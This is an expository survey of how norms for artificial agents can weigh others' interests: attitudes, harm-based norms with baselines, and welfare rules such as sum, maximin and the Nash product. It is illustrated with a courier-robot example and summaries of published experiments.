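Over 30 runs, income from team tasks rose steadily as the weight on points increased. Total income, including outside work, was highest at a weight of 0.3 and fell at higher weights, although the differences near the peak were within the margin of error. Agents with a very strong conscience turned down outside work that would have paid more than the team would have lost. The peak appeared only at the highest task density, ten per time slot. With fewer tasks, total income was about the same over a wide range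 of positive weights and seemed to be highest at zero.

The experiment shows that a heavy weight on a poor proxy for other agents' interests can leave the whole group worse off. The proxy here is brownie points, which reward an agent for loyalty and do not measure what its teammates lose. An agent with an attitude of 1 towards every teammate would accept an offer whenever its own gain exceeded their combined loss, and if it estimated both correctly it would maximise total income. The experiment therefore does not show that a moderate attitude is better than an attitude of 1.

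### How large the weight must be

A social dilemma is a situation in which agents are tempted to act selfishly although they would all be better off if everyone cooperated. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) asked how much of its rewards each agent could keep if the agents signed a contract to share the rest. Each agent keeps a proportion s and divides the remainder equally among the others. With two agents, each then receives

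s × own reward + (1 − s) × the other's reward.

Dividing by s shows that this leads to the same choices as an attitude of (1 − s)/s. But here the agents actually transfer rewards, so a selfish agent has its own reason to act as if it had that attitude, but the agents must be able to make a binding agreement.

Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved if cooperating is best for every agent whatever the others do. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives the other agent 3 by cooperating. They also examine Chicken, in which an agent wants to defect only if the other cooperates, and Stag Hunt, in which it wants to defect only if the other defects. The table also includes the Prisoner's Dilemma from the worked example and shows each share converted into an attitude.

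| Game | Largest share kept | Smallest attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0) | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Chicken | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Stag Hunt | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0) | 3/5 | 2/3 |

At exactly these values an agent may be indifferent between its two actions, so the attitude must be slightly higher to make it prefer cooperation. The two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma differ in a single payoff, yet one needs twice the weight of the other. A designer who does not know the payoffs in advance therefore cannot tell which weight below 1 will be enough. An attitude of 1 always works for dilemmas as Willis and colleagues define them, because cooperation always increases the total payoff.

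With more agents, each has to give away a larger share. In a three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperation benefits the other two by 3/2 each, the largest share an agent can keep falls from 3/4 to 3/5. For n agents the formula is

s = c / (c + d(n − 1)),

where c is the total benefit that one agent's cooperation brings to the others and d is what it gains by defecting. The share approaches zero as the group grows, which suggests that large groups need extreme altruism. But the matching attitude towards each of the other agents is d/c, which does not depend on n. With three agents, each keeps 3/5 of its own reward and receives 1/5 of each of the others' rewards, a ratio of 1/3, just as with two. A contract has to split a limited reward among more and more agents. A norm that sets an attitude doesn't have to split anything.

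Agents can keep more for themselves under a contract if they share only with those who affect them. In another three-agent version, each agent's cooperation benefits only the next agent in a circle. An agent can again keep only 3/5 under equal sharing, but it can keep 3/4 if it gives the rest to the agent whose action affects it. Willis and colleagues find such arrangements by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. On one test game, the computing time grew roughly exponentially with the number of agents, from 0.02 seconds for 8 agents to 86 seconds for 17. An attitude norm doesn't need this calculation, because a weight on an agent that R cannot affect makes no difference to what R does.

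*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) uses a less demanding test, which requires only that a social optimum (an outcome with the highest total payoff) be a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. The selfishness level is the smallest α for which this happens when every agent adds α times the total payoff to its own. This corresponds to an attitude of α/(1 + α). The first Prisoner's Dilemma in the table has a selfishness level of 1/2, which gives an attitude of 1/3, as before. In Stag Hunt the level is 0, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium among selfish agents. Willis and colleagues require a weight of 1/2 there because selfish agents might still fail to reach that equilibrium.

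The selfishness level can also depend on the size of the group. In a public goods game, agents pay into a fund, which an authority multiplies and divides equally among them. If the authority doubles the fund, each agent in a group of five needs an attitude of 3/8, and this value approaches 1/2 as the group grows.

For some games the level is infinite, so no attitude below 1 makes the optimum an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer show this for the tragedy of the commons, in which agents overuse a shared resource. At the optimum, an agent that takes slightly more gains almost exactly what the others lose, so even an agent that gives their loss a weight of 0.99 will take slightly more. The agents may still end up close to the optimum.

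Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) applied these measures to learning agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained agents to be selfish in three simulated environments, then made them share more and more of their rewards. In one seven-agent environment, the total reward averaged 295 when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when it kept 29%. This change raises each agent's attitude towards each of the others from about 0.33 to 0.4. Sharing more did not increase the total. The method accepts any result not statistically worse than the best, so it can miss a small remaining loss. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) still uses Apt and Schäfer's definition, under the name "altruism level".

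### Altruists can still collide

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each can move to its own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and get 1 each. Otherwise they collide and get 0. With attitudes of 1, the payoffs become 2 and 0. The robots' payoffs were already identical, so the weight doesn't help them choose a side. If each picks a side at random, they still collide half the time.

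Such failures can make altruists do worse than agents that follow a simple rule. One of the three-agent games in the 2023 paper by Willis and colleagues has a total payoff of 6 if everyone cooperates, 7 if exactly one agent defects, 5 if two defect and 0 if all three do. Agents with an attitude of 1 all want exactly one of them to defect, but they may not agree on which one. If each expects the other two to cooperate, all three defect and get nothing, whereas the rule "always cooperate" would have given them a total of 6. Equal weights cannot solve this problem because they do not single out one agent to defect. The agents can agree beforehand who will defect and share their rewards unequally to match, or all follow a common signal.

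Damer and Gini's random games had the same problem, since a typical 16-action game had about eight equilibria. When each agent picked an equilibrium at random, cooperation broke down, and agents with lower attitudes did better. Damer and Gini reply that an agent has no reason to hide how it chooses an equilibrium, and that others can learn its method over repeated games. But the others can learn the method only if it is one they have considered, and a newcomer to an open system has no past games for them to learn from. An action restriction such as "keep right" is often an easier remedy, and a weight can then deal with cases where the agents' interests conflict.

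### The need for a common scale

The same attitude can require different actions if one agent's utility scale changes. Suppose S doubles all its payoffs, so that those for the evening are 8, 14 and 18 instead of 4, 7 and 9. S's preferences have not changed, but R's detour now raises S's payoff by 6 instead of 3. On the old scale, R took the direct route at every attitude up to 1. Now R takes the detour if its attitude is between 2/3 and 3/4, and waits if it is higher. In the morning, the threshold falls from 3/7 to 3/14. Adding a constant to all of S's payoffs would not change R's choice, which depends only on the differences between them.

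One of Willis and colleagues' examples multiplies one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by three, apart from a tiny adjustment. Expressed as attitudes, the weights needed for cooperation then change from 1/3 for both players to about 1 for that player and 1/9 for the other. Their contracts therefore require a common currency that all the agents value equally. Traders in an electronic market may nearly have one, but a cleaning robot and a delivery robot from different firms probably don't. A designer can rescale the agents' utilities to a common range, but different rescalings can lead to different verdicts. If the agents report their own utilities, each also has a reason to inflate its numbers, because the same attitude will then make the others give up more for it.

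## Norms against leaving others worse off

A norm can also protect another agent, S, by limiting how far anyone may lower its utility. Such a norm needs a baseline outcome against which to measure gains and harms. An action harms S if it leaves S with less utility than the baseline would have, and the size of the harm is the difference. If S ends up at or above the baseline, the harm is zero, however much better S could have done.

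Three norms use this definition:

- The strict norm forbids any harm.
- The capped norm forbids harm above a fixed limit.
- The proportional norm forbids harm greater than the actor's own gain over the baseline.

The proportional norm is the courier's rule that S must not lose more than the courier gains. The table compares it with the strict norm and a cap of 3 on S's loss, again with waiting as the baseline. In the morning, for instance, the cap rules out the direct route, where S loses 8, but allows the detour, where S loses 1.

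| Time | Strict | Capped at 3 | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Wait | Detour or wait | Detour or wait |
| Afternoon | Wait | Direct or wait | Direct or wait |
| Evening | Wait | Detour or wait | Direct, detour or wait |

Under the strict norm, R must wait all day, because either route always leaves S worse off. In the evening, R therefore misses out on the 3 it would gain from the detour, although S would lose only 2. Only one of the other two norms allows the direct route in the evening, when R would gain 7 and S would lose 5.

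The strict norm does have the advantage of needing no common scale. It depends only on whether S prefers the baseline, so doubling all of S's payoffs doesn't change what it permits. A cap depends on S's units, and the proportional norm compares S's units with R's. If S's evening payoffs doubled, S would lose 10 and 4 on the two routes while R gained 7 and 3 respectively, and the proportional norm would permit only waiting.

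Social scientists call the harms and benefits that an action brings to others its externalities. In *A Taxonomy of Social Norms*, Villatoro follows the sociologist James Coleman in explaining why people want norms about externalities. People who suffer negative externalities want norms that reduce them, and people who cause positive ones want norms that compensate them, but norms against harm serve only the first group.

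### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the morning baseline is that R takes the direct route instead of waiting, with the building and payoffs unchanged. S then gets 1 at the baseline, 8 if R takes the detour and 9 if R waits. None of R's options harms S, so all three norms permit all of them, and a self-interested R takes the direct route, which all three norms forbade when the baseline was waiting. R's owner might defend the new baseline by saying that R has always gone that way, and S's owner might reply that S was there first. Choosing between the baselines therefore means deciding who has the better claim to the corridor.

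Whether these norms differ from an attitude also depends on the baseline. Suppose R maximises its own payoff minus λ times the harm to S. With waiting as the baseline, R makes the same choices as it would with an attitude of λ, because S never does better than when R waits. With the direct route as the baseline, an R with an attitude above 3/7 still makes the detour in the morning, since it counts the 7 that S gains, but an R that counts only harm stays on the direct route however large λ is.

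Researchers have compared baselines for measuring side effects, the damage a robot may do while pursuing an objective that doesn't mention it. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) lists three that Krakovna and colleagues had examined: the initial state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start, and the state that would result if it did nothing at the present step. In the courier example, if S's battery runs down by itself, the initial-state baseline counts the loss against R, which gives R a reason to make up for a loss it did not cause. Under the third baseline, a robot already parked in front of S's door counts as doing no further harm by staying there.

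### Two formal definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action as the baseline. If an agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm to a person with utility U is the expected value of

max{0, U(default action, y*) − U(a, y)},

where y* is the outcome that the default action would have had. The formula takes an expected value because nobody can observe y*.

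Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer treatment 1. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without treatment.

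The difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, so that harm counts for more than benefit. They tested this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. The best dose fell from 19.3 mg a day to 17.3 mg at λ = 100. Patients respond differently to the drug, and near the standard optimum a slightly lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average effect.

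They also prove that an agent cannot reliably avoid harm by maximising a score based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes. Under mild conditions, for any such score, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the highest-scoring policy needlessly harmful. The agent needs a causal model that predicts what would have happened otherwise.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d, which is a number and need not match the result of any particular action. An action x that leads to outcome o harms an agent with utility u if two conditions hold:

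- u(o) < d.
- There are an alternative action x′ and an outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The second condition exempts an actor who could not have done better. A surgeon whose operation can give only temporary relief has not harmed the patient, even though the patient's utility remains below that of a healthy person.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers et al., 2022; expanded version 2026) defines the amount of harm as the largest value of min(d, u(o′)) − u(o) over the alternatives, or zero if that value is negative. If S's default is 5, the direct route harms it by 4 in the morning and by 1 in the evening. The detour harms S only in the afternoon, by 2.

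The two definitions disagree about a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, because the doctor took that action. Beckers and colleagues regard this result as a mistake. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient has a different default in mind, which is no treatment.

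The two accounts also disagree about the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, because they compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment. Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of the 20% who die after treatment 1, which gives the 16%. Both accounts rank treatment 1 as less harmful, but a strict norm would permit it only under the other account.

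### Learning to be considerate

Alamdari and colleagues built concern for others into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their agent does its task and leaves, and other agents then use the environment. Let V(s) be the total reward a later agent can expect when starting from state s. When the first agent finishes in state s′, it receives a bonus of α times the expected value of V(s′), where α is a "caring coefficient". The expectation covers many possible functions V, so the agent need not know who will come next. This makes the method suitable for open systems.

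This bonus rewards the agent for helping as well as for not harming. A second version replaces V(s′) with

min(V(s′), V(s₀)),

where s₀ is the initial state. The agent then loses reward if it leaves others with worse prospects than at the start, but gains nothing by improving them.

Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with agents that each want to play with a doll and lose 1 for every step they take. Under the first version, the first agent leaves the doll closer to most of the others, but under the second it leaves the doll in its original place, because moving it would put one agent further away. The second version still permits an agent to harm another in one respect and make up for it in a different one, since V measures only the total. To support looking at interests in this way, they quote an earlier remark by Amodei and colleagues that "If everyone likes a side effect,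 there's no need to avoid it."

Their numerical results come from versions without a baseline, in which α works much like an attitude. In one experiment, two agents were in a grid world at the same time. Each had to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box there and leave. The first agent learned, while the second followed fixed rules.

| α | First agent | Second agent | Total | First agent's behaviour |
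|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the other go first |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's utility by 1 and spares the second a loss of 90, so it becomes worthwhile once α exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. If the baseline is that the agent returns the key, then keeping it gains the agent 1 and harms the other by 90. The proportional norm would forbid keeping it without anyone having to choose α.

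The experiments were small, and the learner was given information about the other agents' rewards. Alamdari and colleagues did not address how a real system would obtain this information. An earlier method, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), uses the agent's own rewards to estimate those of others, which works only if they want similar things. An agent might also delay finishing its task to avoid a penalty for the state it leaves behind. Alamdari and colleagues prove that delaying cannot benefit the agent if it receives a negative reward for every step and does not discount future rewards. A follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), connects considerate behaviour with pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values differ.

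### Courteous cars

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, applied a similar penalty to driving. Their planner works with costs, so a lower number is better. The car minimises

own cost + λ × max{0, human's cost − human's baseline cost},

and the second term measures its discourtesy to one human driver. For each plan it considers, the car predicts how the human would respond and what that would cost them. Sun and colleagues decided against adding the human's whole cost, because the car would then pay for inconvenience it had not caused and might drive too cautiously.

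They tried three baselines: the human's lowest possible cost if the car were not on the road, if it did everything it could to help, and if it kept doing what it was already doing. The baselines are the same in some situations, such as when the car wants to merge in front of a human driving at a steady speed, who would carry on undisturbed under all three. As λ rose in the simulations, the car left a larger gap and the human braked less. When the human was going slightly faster, a courteous car merged behind instead of in front.

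The choice of baseline changed what the oncoming car did when the human wanted to turn right into its path. If the baseline was the car continuing at its current speed, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so it was not discourteous for the car to go first, and it did. Under the other two baselines, the human would have turned at once, so the car braked to let them turn.

A baseline of full helpfulness can produce odd behavior. In another simulation, an obstacle forced the car to use the human's lane. With a high enough λ, the car reversed to block a third vehicle until the human had passed. The car was courteous only to the human, so it did not count the inconvenience to the third driver.

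Sun and colleagues also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They took 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California, fitted one cost function with the courtesy term and one without it to 100 of them, and used each to plan the other 53. The planner with the courtesy term came closer to the human trajectories than the one without it, and left larger gaps for the driver behind. Testing on the other 53 matters because an extra term can always improve the fit to the first 100. The result shows only that people drive as if they cared about the inconvenience they cause, and designers may want more or less courtesy than that from a robot.

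### Competition and failure to help

Fair competition is a problem for any norm against harm. Suppose S offers to deliver a parcel for 10, and the job would cost it 5. R, whose cost would be 4, wins the job with a sealed bid of 8. Compared with a baseline of R not bidding, R gains 4 and S loses its profit of 5. The strict and proportional norms forbid the bid, and so does a cap of 3. But the customer saves 2, so R and the customer together gain 6, which is more than S loses. A norm based only on the utilities of R and S therefore protects S from competition at the customer's expense.

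A designer could treat S as having no claim to the job and set its default utility at 0. Underbidding S would then count as harmless, but so would jamming its radio so that its bid never arrives, since S also ends up with 0. It works better to use an honest bid by R as the default action, though the norm would still allow jamming whenever R's honest bid would have won. People object to jamming because of the method, so the simplest remedy is a separate action restriction that forbids it.

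Most baselines do not require an agent to help. Suppose S is stuck behind a door, and opening it would lower R's utility by 1 and raise S's by 8. If the baseline is R's absence, R complies with even the strict norm by driving past, whereas an attitude of 0.2 towards S would be enough to make R stop and open the door.

Failing to help sometimes seems to be a harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so his default utility is that of not having them, and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Agents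 in an open system may arrive with different expectations, so the designer has to publish the default along with the norm.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose R takes the direct route in the morning and S gets 1. If R had waited, another courier, T, would have taken the route, and S would still have got 1, so R has done no harm compared with waiting. The same would be true of T if T had gone first and R would have replaced it. S still gets 8 less than it would with an empty corridor, even though no agent has broken even the strict norm.

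Philosophers call this preemption. Beckers and colleagues handle it with a definition of causation in which some facts can be held as they actually were while the action changes. T did not in fact enter the corridor. If T still stays out and R waits, S gets 9, so R's action caused the loss. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by measuring only R's direct effect on S and leaving out its effect on T.

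Richens and colleagues object to the first method with the case of an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper shoots the soldier because the officer does not try, and another would have shot him if the officer had. The soldier would have died either way, but the definition of Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire, and it then counts the officer as having harmed the soldier. Beckers and colleagues object in turn that the second method lets a modeller adjust the verdict by choosing which causal paths to count.

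A thief who steals 1 dollar from Bob, and so stops a second thief from taking 2, seems to have harmed him, but someone who shoots Bob painlessly to save him from being tortured to death arguably has not. Richens and colleagues point out that the two cases have the same causal structure, since in both the agent prevents something worse. A norm for couriers therefore has to specify whether other agents' reactions count.

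The verdict can also depend on which alternatives are considered. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. It steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing and concludes that the car prevented something worse. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he could have avoided both the vehicle and the fence. The manufacturer left that option out because it allows drivers 10 seconds to react, more than the 8 available.

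### Small harms that add up

A cap on the harm each agent may cause does not limit the total harm. If three couriers each reduce S's payoff by 3, all of them keep within a cap of 3, but S loses its whole payoff of 9. A single courier can cause the same loss in three steps if the baseline moves to the current state after each step. The proportional norm does ensure that the couriers together gain as much as S loses, though S still bears the entire loss. The designer could cap the total instead, but would then need a rule for dividing it among the couriers, or the first to arrive could use it all.

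The harms attributed to each agent also may not add up to the total harm. Suppose a corridor jams when more than five robots enter, and each robot's harm is measured by comparing what happened with what would have happened if it had stayed out. If six robots enter, there would have been no jam if any one of them had stayed out, so each has caused the whole harm. If seven enter, the corridor would still have jammed if any one of them had stayed out, so none has harmed anyone by this measure.

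Similar difficulties arise when a norm limits average harm across many agents. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) describes such a limit for software that helps human experts make predictions. The software harms an expert's work only when the expert would have been right without it, and the user sets a bound on the expected harm across all cases. A bound on the average does not control who suffers the harm. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 of 100,000 people. If one policy harms people at random and the other harms only members of a poor minority, the total harm is the same, but most people would judge the policies differently.

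Risk raises the same issue. A policy certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of it, but people find it more troubling to single out a victim. Beckers and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Heidari and colleagues to adjust the probabilities before adding them up, so that small ones count for more. Beckers and colleagues reply that people sometimes exaggerate small probabilities and sometimes ignore them. Ignoring them would be dangerous in a crowded system. If 1,000 robots each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging S, a norm that treats each risk as zero permits all the robots to act, and S has a 63% chance of being damaged.

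## Norms that choose outcomes by a standard of fairness or welfare

A norm can also require agents to aim for whichever outcome a welfare rule ranks highest, based on the utilities of all the agents concerned. If only one agent can act, as in the courier example, it must choose that outcome. If several can act, each must do its part to bring it about.

Three welfare rules are common:

- The sum adds up all the utilities.
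- The minimum counts only the utility of the worst-off agent.
- The Nash product multiplies the agents' gains over their disagreement values, which are the utilities they would get if they failed to agree.

The sum is the utilitarian rule. The minimum follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that the people who benefit least should have priority, and choosing the outcome with the highest minimum is known as maximin. The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. For the courier R and the other agent S in the evening, with disagreement values of zero, the rules give these scores:

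| Evening | Utilities (R, S) | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10, 4 | 14 | 4 | 40 |
| Detour | 6, 7 | 13 | 6 | 42 |
| Wait | 3, 9 | 12 | 3 | 27 |

A norm based on the sum requires the direct route, as does an attitude of 1. The minimum favours the detour, since S would have only 4 if R went directly. The product also favours the detour, because it depends on proportional changes, and the detour loses R 40% of its utility but gains S 75%. All three rules favour the detour in the morning and the direct route in the afternoon.

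The rules can disagree much more in larger groups. Suppose ten agents have a utility of 9 each and an eleventh has 2. The minimum rule ranks an outcome in which everyone has 2.1 above this one, although the total falls from 92 to 23.1. Under the sum rule, it would be better to reduce the eleventh agent's utility to 0 if this raised another agent's by 2.1.

### Rescaling one agent's utilities

Suppose S's designer multiplies all of S's utilities by ten. S still wants exactly what it wanted before, but two of the three verdicts change:

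| Evening, S's utilities × 10 | Utilities (R, S) | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10, 40 | 50 | 10 | 400 |
| Detour | 6, 70 | 76 | 6 | 420 |
| Wait | 3, 90 | 93 | 3 | 270 |

Maximizing the sum now requires R to wait, because S's gains look ten times as large. Maximizing the minimum requires the direct route, because R now has the lower number in every outcome, so the rule picks the outcome R likes best. Maximizing the product still requires the detour, because every product is multiplied by ten and the ranking stays the same.

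Watching S would not reveal which scale is right, because S makes the same choices on both. The sum, like an attitude, needs only a common unit, but the minimum also needs a common zero. If S's original utilities each rose by 3, S would get 7 instead of 4 from the direct route. The lowest utility would then be 7 on that route and R's 6 on the detour, so choosing by the minimum would select the direct route.

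The product avoids the problem of units, but someone has to choose the disagreement values. If waiting is the disagreement outcome, both routes leave S below its disagreement value, so R has to wait. The same dispute over baselines arises for norms against harm.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these rules with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which is also unaffected by rescaling. It measures each agent's gain as a fraction of that agent's largest possible gain and chooses an outcome where the fractions are as equal as possible. In the evening, it chooses the detour, which gives R 60% of its largest possible gain and S 78%, because these fractions are closer together than those under either alternative.

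All four rules are impartial, meaning that it doesn't matter which agent has which utility. They also choose Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, although the minimum and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule need this as an extra condition. The rules differ in other properties:

| Rule | Unaffected by rescaling | Unaffected by options nobody takes | No agent loses when an outcome improves |
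|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | Yes | No |
| Minimum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |

The table's entries for the product assume that agents can also choose between outcomes at random. The courier example illustrates the last two columns. If R could also leave the building, which would give R 0 and S 20, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would switch from the detour to waiting, even though it would not select leaving. If waiting were worth 15 to S instead of 9, the sum and the product would both select waiting. This improvement for S would reduce R's utility to 3, from 10 under the sum and 6 under the product.

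A designer who wants to use the sum could first convert every agent's utilities to a common range. If each agent's worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, the evening sums are 1 for the direct route, 1.03 for the detour and 1 for waiting. If the designer instead divides each agent's utilities by its highest one, the sums are 1.44, 1.38 and 1.3. Both methods cancel the effect of multiplying S's utilities by ten, but the first favours the detour and the second favours the direct route. Neither method helps if an agent misreports how its outcomes compare with one another.

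### Judging an outcome by what the agents missed

Where do people's own ideas of a proper outcome come from? Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, derive them from dissatisfaction. An injunctive norm is a shared view of what people ought to do. In their theory, a player is dissatisfied with an outcome to the extent that other possible outcomes would have been better for that player. If the outcome is x and c was also possible, player i's dissatisfaction because of c is

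dᵢ(x, c) = max{uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(x), 0}.

Adding this up over all possible outcomes c and all players i gives the total dissatisfaction D(x). The outcome with the lowest total is the most appropriate. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov convert the totals to a scale from −1 (least appropriate) to 1 (most appropriate).

In the evening, for example, S gets 4 from the direct route when it could have had 7 or 9, so its dissatisfaction is (7 − 4) + (9 − 4) = 8.

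| Evening | R's dissatisfaction | S's dissatisfaction | Total | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Detour | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 10 | −1 |

The detour is the most appropriate. But if R could not wait, S would miss only 3 if R went directly, while R would miss 4 by making the detour, so the direct route would become the most appropriate. The theory always favours the outcome with the higher sum of utilities when there are only two, but when there are three or more, an option that nobody takes can affect which of the others is most appropriate.

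Kimbrough and Vostroknutov regard this dependence on the available options as a strength, because people in earlier experiments shared money differently when the experimenters added or removed an option. In an open system it is a drawback for a norm, because whoever chooses the options can influence what counts as fair. Suppose one agent divides 10 units with another and may give away 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. The theory makes giving 2 the norm because it is the middle option, even though an equal split is available.

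In another of their examples, one player divides a pie with a receiver. If both value it equally, each should get half under the theory. If each slice is worth γ times as much to the receiver, the receiver should get γ/(1 + γ) of the pie, which is three-quarters when γ is 3. In that case, maximizing the sum of the two utilities would give the receiver the whole pie, maximizing their product would give half, and maximizing the smaller utility would give only a quarter, which makes the utilities equal.

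Like the sum, the dissatisfaction rule requires utilities to be measured in a common unit. If S's evening utilities are ten times as large, the totals become 80, 24 and 10, and waiting is the most appropriate outcome. The theory also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's utilities and agrees on whose dissatisfaction counts. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov admit that this is implausible and suggest that many disagreements about norms arise where this assumption fails. They allow for different weights, such as for a player with a prior claim to the resources, but the theory does not provide them.

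### Inequity aversion

Researchers who wanted artificial agents to act fairly first borrowed a model of people who dislike inequality. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999. For two agents with payoffs rᵢ and rⱼ, agent i's modified payoff is

rᵢ − α × max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β × max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term lowers agent i's payoff when the other agent is ahead, much like envy, and the β term lowers it when agent i is ahead, much like guilt. With more than two agents, each term is an average over all the others.

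*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted this formula to learning agents. The agents earned rewards at different times, so the formula compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less. Groups of five agents collected apples in two games and could fine one another. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and an area with no apples left never recovers.

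Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt worked particularly well if enough agents had it, but envy did not increase cooperation. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even if only one agent in five was envious. Envy helped because envious agents fined those that took too much. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to timing. An agent that overharvests gets its apples at once and suffers the shortage much later, but guilt or a fine lowers its reward immediately.

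Inequity aversion is closer to an attitude that changes with which agent is ahead than to a welfare rule. Between two agents, β corresponds to an attitude of β/(1 − β) when agent i is ahead, and α to an attitude of −α/(1 + α) when it is behind. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which correspond to attitudes of −0.83 and 0.05. An agent with these values would prefer an outcome where both agents get 2 to one where it gets 3 and the other gets 4. None of the four welfare rules would select the first outcome over the second, because both agents are worse off in the first.

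Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, kept only the guilt. In their framework, Cha, agents learn norms by interacting instead of receiving them from the designer, and newcomers learn from the experience of similar agents already in the system. They tested Cha on a simulated road junction with 30% more traffic from north to south than from east to west. The vehicles learned that east-west traffic should stop when two vehicles were about to collide, which reduced the average delay but could leave some vehicles waiting a long time.

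Mashayekhi and colleagues then added guilt. If vehicle j's total cost from waiting exceeded vehicle i's by more than a threshold c, vehicle i lost

β × (cost of j − cost of i − c)

from the utility of going first. With β = 0.5 and c = 4, north-south vehicles learned to give way to vehicles that had waited much longer. The number of vehicles with the longest delay, six time steps, fell from 650 to 425.

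Mashayekhi and colleagues describe this as promoting maximin, but the longest delay was still six steps, so nothing had improved by a strict maximin standard. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same, also rose among the roughly 0.1% of vehicles with the longest delays. It rose because these vehicles had all waited six steps before, and now some waited five. None waited longer, so inequality within a group can be a poor guide to how its members are doing.

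### Building maximin into learning agents

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, build the group's lowest well-being into the rewards of their RAWL·E agents. After each action, an agent adds 0.4 to its own reward if this minimum has risen and subtracts 0.4 if it has fallen. Well-being is a proxy for utility, based on an agent's health and the berries it carries, and all the agents can observe it.

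In the description of the experiments, the penalty applies when an agent could have raised the minimum and did not. A penalty for lowering the minimum only discourages agents from harming the worst-off agent, whereas a penalty for failing to raise it also requires them to help.

The agents gather berries on a grid and eat them or throw them to one another. In the "capabilities" scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment" scenario, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots produce more than others. Woodgate and colleagues compared groups of four RAWL·E agents with groups of four ordinary learners over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps. Both kinds of agent got a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry. RAWL·E agents got less than ordinary learners for gathering and eating, so that the bonus would not give them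 more reward overall.

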